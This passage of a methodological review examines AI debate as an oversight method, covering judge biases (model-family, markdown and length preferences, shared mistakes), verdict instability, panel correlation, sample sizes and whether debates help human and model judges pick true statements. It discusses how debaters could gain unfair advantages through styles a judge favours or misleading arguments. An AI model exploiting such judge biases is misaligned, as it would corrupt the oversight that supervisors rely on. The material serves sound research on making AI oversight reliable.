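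The study's four model families all date from 2024, and its judges compared single answers rather than debates. Family preference might be stronger in a debate because the judge reads several speeches from each side, or weaker because each debater points out the other's mistakes. The study also left out closed models and questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

### Where the judge's family made little difference

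Some evaluations with newer models found little sign of family preference. For *User as Code* (2026), a paper on memory for AI assistants, Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged 7,700 Gemini-written answers that Gemini 3 Flash had already judged. On one of the two sets of questions, the judges' agreement beyond chance was between 0.89 and 0.97 for every system, where 1 is perfect. The ranking of the systems was stable on both sets, but this is weak evidence because a preference for Gemini's writing would have helped every system. The close agreement is better evidence, though questions about stored facts probably leave a judge less room for taste than a contest between two arguments.

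*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each scored explanations of how parts of a neural network work. For description quality, GPT-5.4 gave its own model 0.48, while Gemini gave it 0.58. Gemini also gave Claude 0.09 more than GPT-5.4 did, so the gap reflects Gemini's greater leniency rather than GPT-5.4 marking its own model down. When judges give scores instead of choosing winners, the analysis needs to account for leniency as well as hold the candidate fixed.

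The same paper's task accuracy scores do fit a pattern of each judge favoring its own model. GPT-5.4 scored its own model 0.06 higher than Gemini did, Gemini scored its own 0.05 higher than GPT-5.4 did, and both gave Claude the same score. These differences are small and did not change the ranking.

### How an unrelated judge can favour one debater

If judges favour text that they find predictable, a judge can favour a debater from another model family. Suppose debaters A and B argue equally well, but judge C finds A's speeches more predictable, by one standard deviation of the differences that Awuni and colleagues observed. In their model, a difference of that size corresponds to about a 54% chance of winning, rather than 50%. A would have this advantage if predictability causes the preference and the effect carries over to debates, but neither has been shown.

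Overlapping training data could produce such a difference. C's developer may have trained it on text that A wrote, or C may share more of its web training data with A than with B. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that, among judges that read images as well as text, models built on Qwen tended to favour one another, and LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour later models that inherited much of its training process. An experimenter should therefore check what a judge was built from as well as which company released it.

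If the candidate judges are open-weight models, the experimenter can measure the problem directly before the main experiment. A and B each write speeches for the same sides of some practice questions, and the experimenter calculates how predictable each model's speeches are to each candidate judge. The better choice is a judge to which both models' speeches are about equally predictable. This method doesn't work with closed models whose token probabilities aren't available.

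### Layout and length

Judges also differ in how strongly they favor particular kinds of presentation. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. In another 50 pairs, one answer was usually a padded version of the other, with no new facts. The table gives the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for its rival, so a judge with no preference would score zero.

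| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Some preference for markdown may be reasonable because it can make an answer easier to read, but every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. The preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing.

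Soumik concludes that Claude prefers shorter answers. With only 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's score of −0.12 is compatible with no preference. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to dismiss this way. All five judges usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete.

Suppose debater A, a Claude model, writes its speeches with headings and lists, and debater B, a Llama model, writes plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o would both be judges from a third family, but A would have a large advantage with Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost none with GPT-4o. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60. A common format and a word limit are a simpler way to deal with preferences about format and length, but they leave subtler ones, such as a preference for cautious wording, which these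 tests did not measure.

### Shared mistakes

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will not notice them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Suppose that two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is

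(0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen).

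The pattern extended beyond families. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, because capable judges resemble capable models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, all statistically significant. These correlations don't prove that the similarity caused the higher marks.

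When debaters are assigned sides and then swap, a mistake about the answer that the judge shares with one debater mainly reduces the judge's accuracy. In Goel's experiment, each model chose its own answers, so a judge with the same misconception rewarded it. Suppose instead that A and C both wrongly believe that 91 is prime, and that A and B each defend "prime" once. C will lean towards whichever debater is defending "prime", so A gains nothing over B, but C is more likely to give the wrong verdict. If C likes A's style, however, A has an unfair advantage on both sides.

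A could still benefit from mistakes it shares with C about supporting facts. Whichever side A defends, it might cite a false claim that C also believes, and C would have no reason to doubt the claim until B objected.

A judge from a third family may also offer less protection against shared mistakes as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. All those models date from early 2025 or before, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

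### A judge also has to be competent

A model from a third family is not necessarily a good judge. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), three models from different families and ten people judged whether each of 100 test cases was well formed. Claude agreed with the majority of the people on 99 cases, Qwen-2.5-72B on 79 and DeepSeek-V3 on 58. The majority approved 87 cases, so a judge that approved every case would have agreed with the majority more often than Qwen or DeepSeek did.

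A strict rule against shared families could therefore exclude the best judge. If one of the debaters were a Claude model, only the two weaker of these three judges would remain. That loss would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bias of a few points. When all the questions come from one subject, Moniri and colleagues suggest a judge that can consult a suitable knowledge base, and this access may well matter more than the judge's family.

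### Having every family judge every pair

A single judge's bias cannot be detected, because there are no other verdicts to compare with its own. Awuni and colleagues solve this by having every family judge every pair, and their design would also work for debates. It requires at least four families, because with three, each pair has only one unrelated judge.

Each of the six pairs debates every question four times to cover both sides and both speaking orders, for 24 debates per question. All four families judge each debate, giving 96 verdicts per question. The judges all read the same transcript of each debate, so any difference between their verdicts has to come from the judges themselves.

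Suppose A wins these invented shares of its debates against B:

| Judge's family | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A | 68% |
| B | 54% |
| C | 64% |
| D | 58% |

The average is 61%. Judges A and B each lean towards their own family by 7 points. C and D are unrelated to both debaters but still differ by 6 points, so they can't both be neutral unless the gap is due to chance. An experimenter who used only C would have reported a much larger lead for A than one who used only D. With 400 debates and independent verdicts, the standard error of the gap between C and D would be about 3.4 points, so ruling out chance would take a larger experiment.

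Questions with known answers help explain why the judges differ. If judge C gives debater A more wins than judge D does, whether A defends the correct answer or the wrong one, C is probably biased towards something in A's writing. If the extra wins come only when A defends the correct answer, C may be better than D at recognising A's good arguments.

Even this design can't detect a preference that all the judges share. If all four favor A's confident tone, A's win rate rises with every judge and the increase looks like skill. People would have to judge a sample of the same transcripts to expose the preference, as the annotators did for Awuni and colleagues, although people may favor a confident tone too.

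The legal experiment by Suttle and Lillis is already close to this design, because its 20 judges read arguments from the same four advocates. An easy first test of family preference would be to compare how each advocate did with judges from its own developer and with the other judges. The experiment only resembles a debate, though, because each advocate made one argument and never replied to its opponent.

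## How far the result depends on the run, the judge and the number of debates

Suppose model A wins 61% of its debates against model B. That figure would probably change if the experimenter ran the same judge again on the same transcripts, gave the transcripts to another judge, or held new debates on new questions. Verdict stability is how often a verdict stays the same when the run, the speaking order or the judge changes. Stable verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, since a judge that always picks the first speaker would give the same verdict on every rerun.

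### Running the same judge again

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each token. At temperature zero it should always pick the most probable one, so a judge should give the same transcript the same verdict every time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested this with four judges on Google's cloud platform. Each judge compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed reference model, and repeated every comparison ten times. The prompts came from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two collections of open-ended requests. The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same pair of answers.

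| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini's flip rate of about 5% on Arena-Hard comes entirely from a minority of the comparisons. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of them. In the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, which gives the overall rate (0.125 × 0.396). If only one run had differed in each of these unsettled comparisons, two runs would have disagreed 20% of the time, because one differing run creates 9 disagreements among the 45 possible pairs. The verdict was not far from a coin toss in half of the unsettled comparisons, which split seven to three or closer.

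Debates between well-matched models may well produce higher flip rates. In a pilot, Ayyagari had two of the judges, Haiku and Gemini, compare two closely related Gemini models. Haiku's flip rate was 2.9% and Gemini's was between 6.2% and 7.6%. These rates were all higher than in the main experiment, although the verdict format was different too. The platform may also have answered some repeated requests with stored replies, which would make a judge seem more consistent than it is. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget it accepts, so its flip rate could differ in normal use.

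The cause is uncertain. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how the arithmetic rounds, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Ayyagari treats this as a hypothesis because the experiment measured only the verdicts.

### Why a stable winner can hide unstable verdicts

In all ten of Gemini's runs, the same models beat the reference model overall, and the same five ranked highest. This is compatible with a 5% flip rate because the flips mostly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons.

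As with order reversals, two runs of a judge that picks A with probability *p* disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. The variance that comes from rerunning is therefore half the flip rate, *f*/2, and over *n* debates the number of wins has a standard deviation of

√(*n* × *f*/2).

With 500 debates and a flip rate of 4.94%, the standard deviation is 3.5 wins, or 0.7 percentage points. A debater that wins 60% of them is 50 wins above half, so it would keep its lead in any plausible rerun. With 20 debates and the same judge, the standard deviation is 0.7 wins, so a rerun can easily turn a 10–10 tie into an 11–9 victory.

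The order of closely matched models is less stable. With Gemini as the judge, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B won 39.6% and 39.3% of their AlpacaEval comparisons, and they changed places in four of the ten runs. Even Haiku, which almost never changed a verdict, produced a different top five in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because the models in fifth and sixth place were almost tied. A ranking can therefore be unstable despite a low flip rate, and the winner can stay the same even when the flip rate is high.

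A supervisor who uses a debate to decide one question, such as whether a particular piece of code is safe, cannot average out a flipped verdict over other debates. The supervisor should instead run the judge several times on the same debate and treat a split as a sign that the debate did not settle the question.

### More reruns or more questions

When comparing two debaters, it is better to spend a budget on new questions than on rerunning the judge. If a debater wins 60% of the time, the variance of a single verdict is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At Gemini's flip rate, about 0.025 of that comes from differences between runs of the judge. Averaging five runs per debate lowers the total to about 0.22, a reduction of 8%, while using five times as many questions reduces the variance of the measured win rate by 80%. New debates cost more than new verdicts, but rarely enough to make reruns the better choice.

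Ayyagari reached a similar conclusion by resampling the data. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbours on the Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate when only the choice of prompts varied, and three were too close when only the judge's run varied. When both varied, the number was again six, so a perfectly repeatable judge would have left nearly the same uncertainty.

These experiments kept the models' answers fixed. Debaters would also write different speeches if they argued the same question again, and their new arguments might change the verdict more than rerunning the judge does. An experimenter can separate the two effects by holding several debates on some of the questions and having the judge read each transcript several times.

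### How often two judges agree

The LLM Debate Benchmark, Mazur's public ranking of models, runs ten-speech debates and has the models swap sides. Three judges read each debate, and the benchmark avoids judges from a debater's own model family where feasible. The judges agreed about 58% of the time when ties counted as verdicts and about 85% of the time on clear wins. The margins of victory they awarded had a correlation of about 0.43. The judges evidently agreed more on who won than on whether the win was clear or how large it was.

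Some agreement arises by chance, so raw percentages can mislead. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Goel and colleagues applied the same formula to overlapping mistakes.

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each gave verdicts at random in its usual proportions. If both judges choose each debater half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. If each judge instead declares a tie in 30% of debates and divides the rest evenly, chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.35² + 0.35², or about 34%, and 58% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.37. The 30% is an assumption, but the example shows why the 85% and 58% should not be compared directly.

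Judges can have a high kappa without being right or even reading the arguments. Suppose two judges always pick the first speaker, and each debater speaks first in half the debates. Each judge then gives each debater half the wins, so chance agreement is 50%. But the judges agree on every debate, so their kappa is 1. Swapping the speaking order would expose the bias, because both judges would then pick the other debater.

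### Six judges with the same ranking

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, ran the same tournament under seven judges. One debater defended the official answer to an exam question, and the other defended an alternative it had made up. The judge did not know the official answer. After each round, it could name a winner or ask for another round. If it had not named a winner after five rounds, the defender of the official answer won. Each of the four debaters faced the other three in both roles on 50 questions, so each took part in 300 debates per tournament. The table gives their wins.

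| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 191 | 126 | 68 |
| Mistral Large | 209 | 176 | 122 | 93 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 202 | 190 | 127 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 169 | 167 | 147 | 117 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 |

The first six judges ranked the debaters identically. Four debaters can finish in 24 different orders, so this agreement is very unlikely to be luck. Cao and Zhao conclude that the ranking is robust as long as the judge can follow instructions.

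The ranking was easy to get right, though. When the four models answered the exam questions alone, they scored 70%, 62%, 38% and 34%, in the same order, so a judge needs little discernment to tell the first two from the last two. The top two were harder to separate, and the two Llama judges put them only five and two wins apart. If the debates were independent and the two models equally good, the difference in wins would have a standard deviation of about 14 by chance alone. Those judges could easily have ranked that pair in the opposite order.

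A preference that all the judges share, such as one for confident prose, could also produce matching rankings. Two of the six judges were the same Llama model before and after extra training on the exam questions, so the judges were not six independent checks.

The margins differ between judges far more than the ranks do. Mistral Large won 78% of its debates with GPT-4o mini as judge and 56% with Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this difference may come from the debates rather than the judging, since each judge had a separate tournament and its requests for further rounds affected how long the debates lasted. Giving every judge the same transcripts would have avoided this problem.

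The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, kept failing to give its verdict in the required format, and the program then awarded the win to the defender of the official answer. Since every model defended that answer in half its debates, all four finished with about 150 wins. On their own, these totals might make the debaters look equally good. In Ayyagari's pilot, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable, mostly because the text hit a length limit before reaching the verdict. Requiring a fixed data format almost eliminated these failures. Experimenters should count unreadable verdicts separately for each judge instead of converting them into wins.

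Ayyagari's experiment gives a more demanding comparison, because several of its ten models were closely matched. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, but only one on AlpacaEval. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

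In one case that failed, Gemini was the only judge to place Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. This could be self-preference, but the judges may also have differed in how they treated incomplete answers, since about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers had stopped at a length limit.

### When a majority of judges helps

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such judges, the figure rises to 90%. But when judges are usually wrong, their majority is less accurate than a single judge. If misleading arguments fool each of three judges 60% of the time, and their mistakes are again independent, the majority is right in only 35% of those debates.

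A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge alone. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, again independently, the majority is right in 79% of debates.

The larger problem is that model judges do not make independent mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. These questions are simpler than debates, but a hundred people had labelled each one, and the majority label served as the correct answer. The table compares the panel with its best member on three sets of 1,000 questions.

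| Set | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual strengths but independent mistakes would have reached about 94% accuracy. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas a unanimous answer from nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be wrong.

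A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlated mistakes cost. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of a single judge. An average of *m* independent judges would have 1/*m* times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

*m* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

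In Kohli's experiment, *r* was 0.391 on MNLI, so nine judges gave an *m* of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise *m* above 1/*r*, which is 2.6 here. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Some of that correlation may be unavoidable with this measure, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. When a hundred people split almost evenly, the majority view is an unreliable standard for the correct answer, and judges who all reject it for the same good reason are counted as making the same mistake.

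The comparison with the best judge also favors the single judge, because identifying the best one required an answer key. An experimenter without a key may pick an average judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. In debates on open questions, where nobody can check which judge is best, protection against picking a weak judge is a good reason to use several.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, reports a panel that outperformed each of its members. By the same formula, the paper's 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At these correlations, three judges from the same family are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families to 1.8.

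Rerunning a single judge adds even less. At Gemini's flip rate, the verdicts of two runs correlate at about 0.9, so ten runs give about as much information as 1.1 independent votes. Giving one model several personas, as in the D3 courtroom procedure, probably leaves much of this correlation. For a small panel, three competent judges from different model families are therefore better than many prompts or reruns of one judge.

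### Letting the judges talk to each other

Judges who discuss a debate before voting may point out things that others missed, but they may also talk each other out of a sound verdict. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested a version of this discussion with one judge and one critic. The judge scored a pair of answers, the critic replied, and the judge could revise its scores over three rounds. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree.

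The researchers then measured how often the verdict stayed the same after a change that should not affect it. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one of them, claimed that most people preferred one, or asked for reasoning first. When GPT-4o mini was both judge and critic on a set of conversation tasks, swapping the order left its verdict unchanged 79.3% of the time before the discussion, 66.7% after one round and 64.8% after three. Its consistency under the other three changes fell by 8 to 10 percentage points in the first round. Consistency fell similarly for every other combination of judge and critic, and further rounds did not reverse the drop.

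Discussion in this form made the verdicts less stable, and Ma and colleagues conclude that it amplifies bias. Their measure can't quite establish that conclusion, because a verdict can differ between two runs with the same prompt. Consistency fell under all four changes, but this would also happen if discussion simply made verdicts more random. Repeating the discussion with an unchanged prompt would show how much of the drop is noise.

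In another arrangement, each judge wrote its judgment independently, and a further model, the meta-judge, read them all and either chose one or wrote its own. Consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's, though it improved somewhat for order swaps with a larger pool of judges. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 79.3% to 81.9% on the conversation tasks when the model wrote its own verdict after reading four judgments.

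In the running example, the experimenter should therefore collect each judge's verdict before any judge sees another's. If a discussion follows, the independent verdicts show whether it changed the result.

### Thirteen wins in twenty debates

Suppose that A wins 13 of 20 debates against B, or 65%. If the two were equally good, A would still win 13 or more about 13% of the time. The 95% Wilson interval for A's true win rate runs from about 43% to 82%. It contains every true rate *p* for which the observed 65% lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20). So A could be a much better debater than B or slightly worse.

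Small advantages take many debates to detect. Suppose that A's true win rate is 55% and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of finding a significant difference from 50%, using the usual 5% threshold. With *n* independent debates, the standard error is about 0.5/√*n*. The observed rate must exceed 50% by 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true rate must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The gap of 0.05 must therefore equal about 2.8 × 0.5/√*n*, which gives roughly 780 debates.

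The number of debates needed to show that a debater's true win rate differs from 50% is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A true win rate of 60% takes about 190 debates to detect, and one of 52% takes about 4,900. A tournament with 50 questions can distinguish a strong debater from a weak one, but not two debaters ranked next to each other.

### Several debates on one question

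The figure of 780 is for independent debates, but debates on the same question usually resemble each other. If the evidence for the correct answer is easy to quote, the correct side may win all four versions of the debate (two assignments of sides, each in two speaking orders).

Suppose an experimenter holds four debates on each of 50 questions and the correct side wins 60% of the 200 debates. If the debates were independent, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points. If all four debates on a question ended the same way, the experiment would have only 50 independent observations, and the standard error would be 6.9 points. The formula for panels covers the cases in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes on the same question, four debates count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones. An experiment that needs 780 independent debates would then need about 490 questions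 and 1,950 debates.

Repeating a question with the sides swapped can help when comparing debaters A and B, because the swap cancels any advantage the question gives to one side. The same debates can therefore give a precise comparison of the debaters but an imprecise estimate of judge accuracy.

The safest calculation treats each question as one observation. The experimenter averages the four results on each question and computes the standard error from the spread of those averages. Alternatively, the experimenter can use a bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result from all the debates on the drawn questions. The spread of results over thousands of such draws gives the confidence interval.

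Several verdicts on one debate cause the same difficulty. In *This House Debates AI*, the language model had a win rate of 51.2% over 100 debates with five raters each, which matches 256 of 500 ratings. If the ratings were independent, the 95% interval would extend 4.4 points either way. If the five raters of a debate always agreed, it would extend 9.8 points. The correct margin is presumably between the two, though it may be wider still because only 20 people supplied the human side of all 100 debates. The model might have been somewhat better or somewhat worse at debating than its opponents.

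### From wins to ratings

When many models debate each other, win rates depend on whom each model happened to face. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving every debater a single strength, *s*. The probability that A beats B is

*s*_A/(*s*_A + *s*_B).

A computer program chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With these strengths, each debater is expected to win as many debates as it actually won.

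Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 debates and B beats C in 60 of 100, while A and C never meet. If C's strength is 1, B's is 1.5 and A's is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The model predicts that A would beat C in 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of their debates. On the Elo scale, A is about 70 points above B, and B is about 70 points above C.

If A and C then met and each won 50 of 100 debates, no set of strengths could fit all three results. The best-fitting strengths would give A a 53% chance of beating B and a 57% chance of beating C, but A won 60% and 50% of those debates. These results could occur if C were unusually good at exposing A's weaknesses. A single rating per debater hides such patterns, so experimenters should also publish the results for each pair.

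In Cao and Zhao's main tournament, eleven models formed 55 pairs, and the results contained only one slight violation of a consistent order. This supports rating the models on one scale, though it doesn't prove that the predicted percentages are right. Cao and Zhao also found that adding one model changed DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry rating from 1963 to 1981, and they chose another system, TrueSkill, partly because its ratings moved less. The 18-point change matters only if the gaps between models changed too, because adding the same number to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged.

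When every pair of models debates equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the models in the same order as their total wins. It is most useful when some pairs have debated more often than others or not at all. The experimenter can also add terms for defending the correct answer and for speaking first, so that an unbalanced schedule doesn't distort the ratings. Like the swaps, these terms can't remove the effect of a judge's preference for one debater's style.

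### Showing that a bias is small

A small experiment will miss most biases, so a paper that reports no significant position bias may be wrong to call its judge fair. If the first speaker wins 54 of 100 debates, the result does not differ significantly from 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the win rate extends to 63%.

To show that a bias is small, the experimenter first decides how much bias is tolerable. If the first speaker's win rate may differ from 50% by up to 5 points, an equivalence test checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for that rate lies between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% because the test checks each limit separately with a 5% risk of error. The following results are invented and assume independent debates.

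| First speaker's wins | 90% interval | Significant bias? | Shown to be within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 (50%) | 42% to 58% | no | no |
| 1,020 of 2,000 (51%) | 49% to 53% | no | yes |
| 1,060 of 2,000 (53%) | 51% to 55% | yes | yes |

The first experiment's result was even, but it can't establish fairness. The last experiment found a real bias that is small enough to accept. With an unbiased judge, an experiment needs about 860 debates to have an 80% chance of passing this test. The experimenter has to set the margin of acceptable bias in advance, because almost any result would pass if the margin could be chosen afterwards.

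Ayyagari's pilot ruled out only a large position bias. Ayyagari reversed the order of the two answers on 80 prompts, found almost the same flip rate both ways (2.86% and 2.89% for Haiku), and concluded that position bias was ruled out for that pair of models. But a flip rate compares runs with the same order, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of zero both ways. Better evidence is that the same model won overall in both orders. That excludes a bias strong enough to decide the contest, but one of the two models was clearly stronger, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. In the main experiment, the reference answer always came first, so any such bias would have stayed in the results.

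The margin should be stricter for a bias that the swaps don't cancel. For example, a 5-point preference for A's writing would account for almost half of an 11-point lead.

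## Whether the judge picks the correct side

A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its verdicts in Ayyagari's reruns, but the prompts had no answer key, so nobody could tell how many were right. To measure accuracy, experimenters need questions they know the answers to, ideally ones the judge can't already answer.

Besides running consultancy for comparison, many experiments ask for a judgment before the debate. Comparing it with the verdict separates two effects that a single accuracy figure combines. Suppose a judge starts out right on a share *a* of the questions. The debate leads it to correct a share *c* of its mistakes and to abandon a share *d* of its right answers. Its accuracy then changes by

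(1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*.

Suppose debate corrects 30% of a judge's wrong initial answers (*c*) and overturns 10% of its right ones (*d*). A judge that starts at 50% accuracy then gains 10 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 6. Debate can therefore help a less accurate judge and harm a more accurate one, even when *c* and *d* are the same for both.

### When the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see

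Khan and colleagues reported the clearest early success in 2024, using debaters who could read a story that the judge could not. When judges saw only the question and the two answers, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After a debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. These judges had little prior knowledge that a misleading argument could override, and the debaters could give them verified quotations from the story.

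In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on a wider range of questions. Debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, but when they all had the same material, it was little better than letting the judge answer alone. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of those results, debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

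### People and models reading the same debates

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues gave people and models the same debates to judge, with no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In one pair on nuclear fusion, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a British research reactor, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never generated any plasma. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, each arguing for one statement.

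The experiment used 507 participants and more than 75,000 model decisions. Each participant first gave an opinion on the general topic, such as whether anyone has achieved controlled fusion. The researchers called participants with the correct general belief "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again.

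Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same statements alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 people switching to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one.

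Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose by 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 10 points after a debate.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is modest and, with 92 people, not significantly better than guessing. In two other conditions, 232 people also read a debate and gave their own verdicts before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy rose by less, 11.0 points in one condition and 3.8 in the other. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 people switched to the correct side and 25 switched away from it. This rise is very unlikely to be chance, so debate did help people, but about 10 points is a better estimate of the gain than the 16 in the headline result.

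In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who started with an erroneous general belief, so they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy in the grounded group rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant on its own.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% of them were right. That isn't significantly above chance, and the difference from the main condition could be as large as 15 points in either direction. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the benefit transfers, although the researchers take it as a sign that it does.

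A supervisor could make better use of these judges by acting only on their confident verdicts. In a sample that combined two of the conditions, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts were given with that much confidence, so the supervisor would need another way to decide the rest.

### The results for each model judge

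The table shows how often model judges picked the true statement when the researchers gave them no prior belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

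Two other small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also became less accurate, but not significantly. Only GPT-5.2 clearly became more accurate, and even that result is weaker evidence than its p-value implies, because each judge read every debate in two orders and the test counts the two verdicts as separate observations even though both concern the same arguments.

The results don't follow a clear pattern by model family. Of the three Google models, one improved by 3 points, one hardly changed, and the smallest, Gemma, fell by 25. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge from the debaters' own family, but family preference can't explain its decline because both debaters were Claude models. Carro and colleagues suggest that it may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit from the debates. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is newer and generally stronger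 than Claude Sonnet 4 but still benefited.

The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. This describes only how much the judges improved. Every proprietary model in the table was more accurate before the debate than people were after it. The models had probably learned many of the answers in training, and a supervisor of future systems can't count on already knowing the answers.

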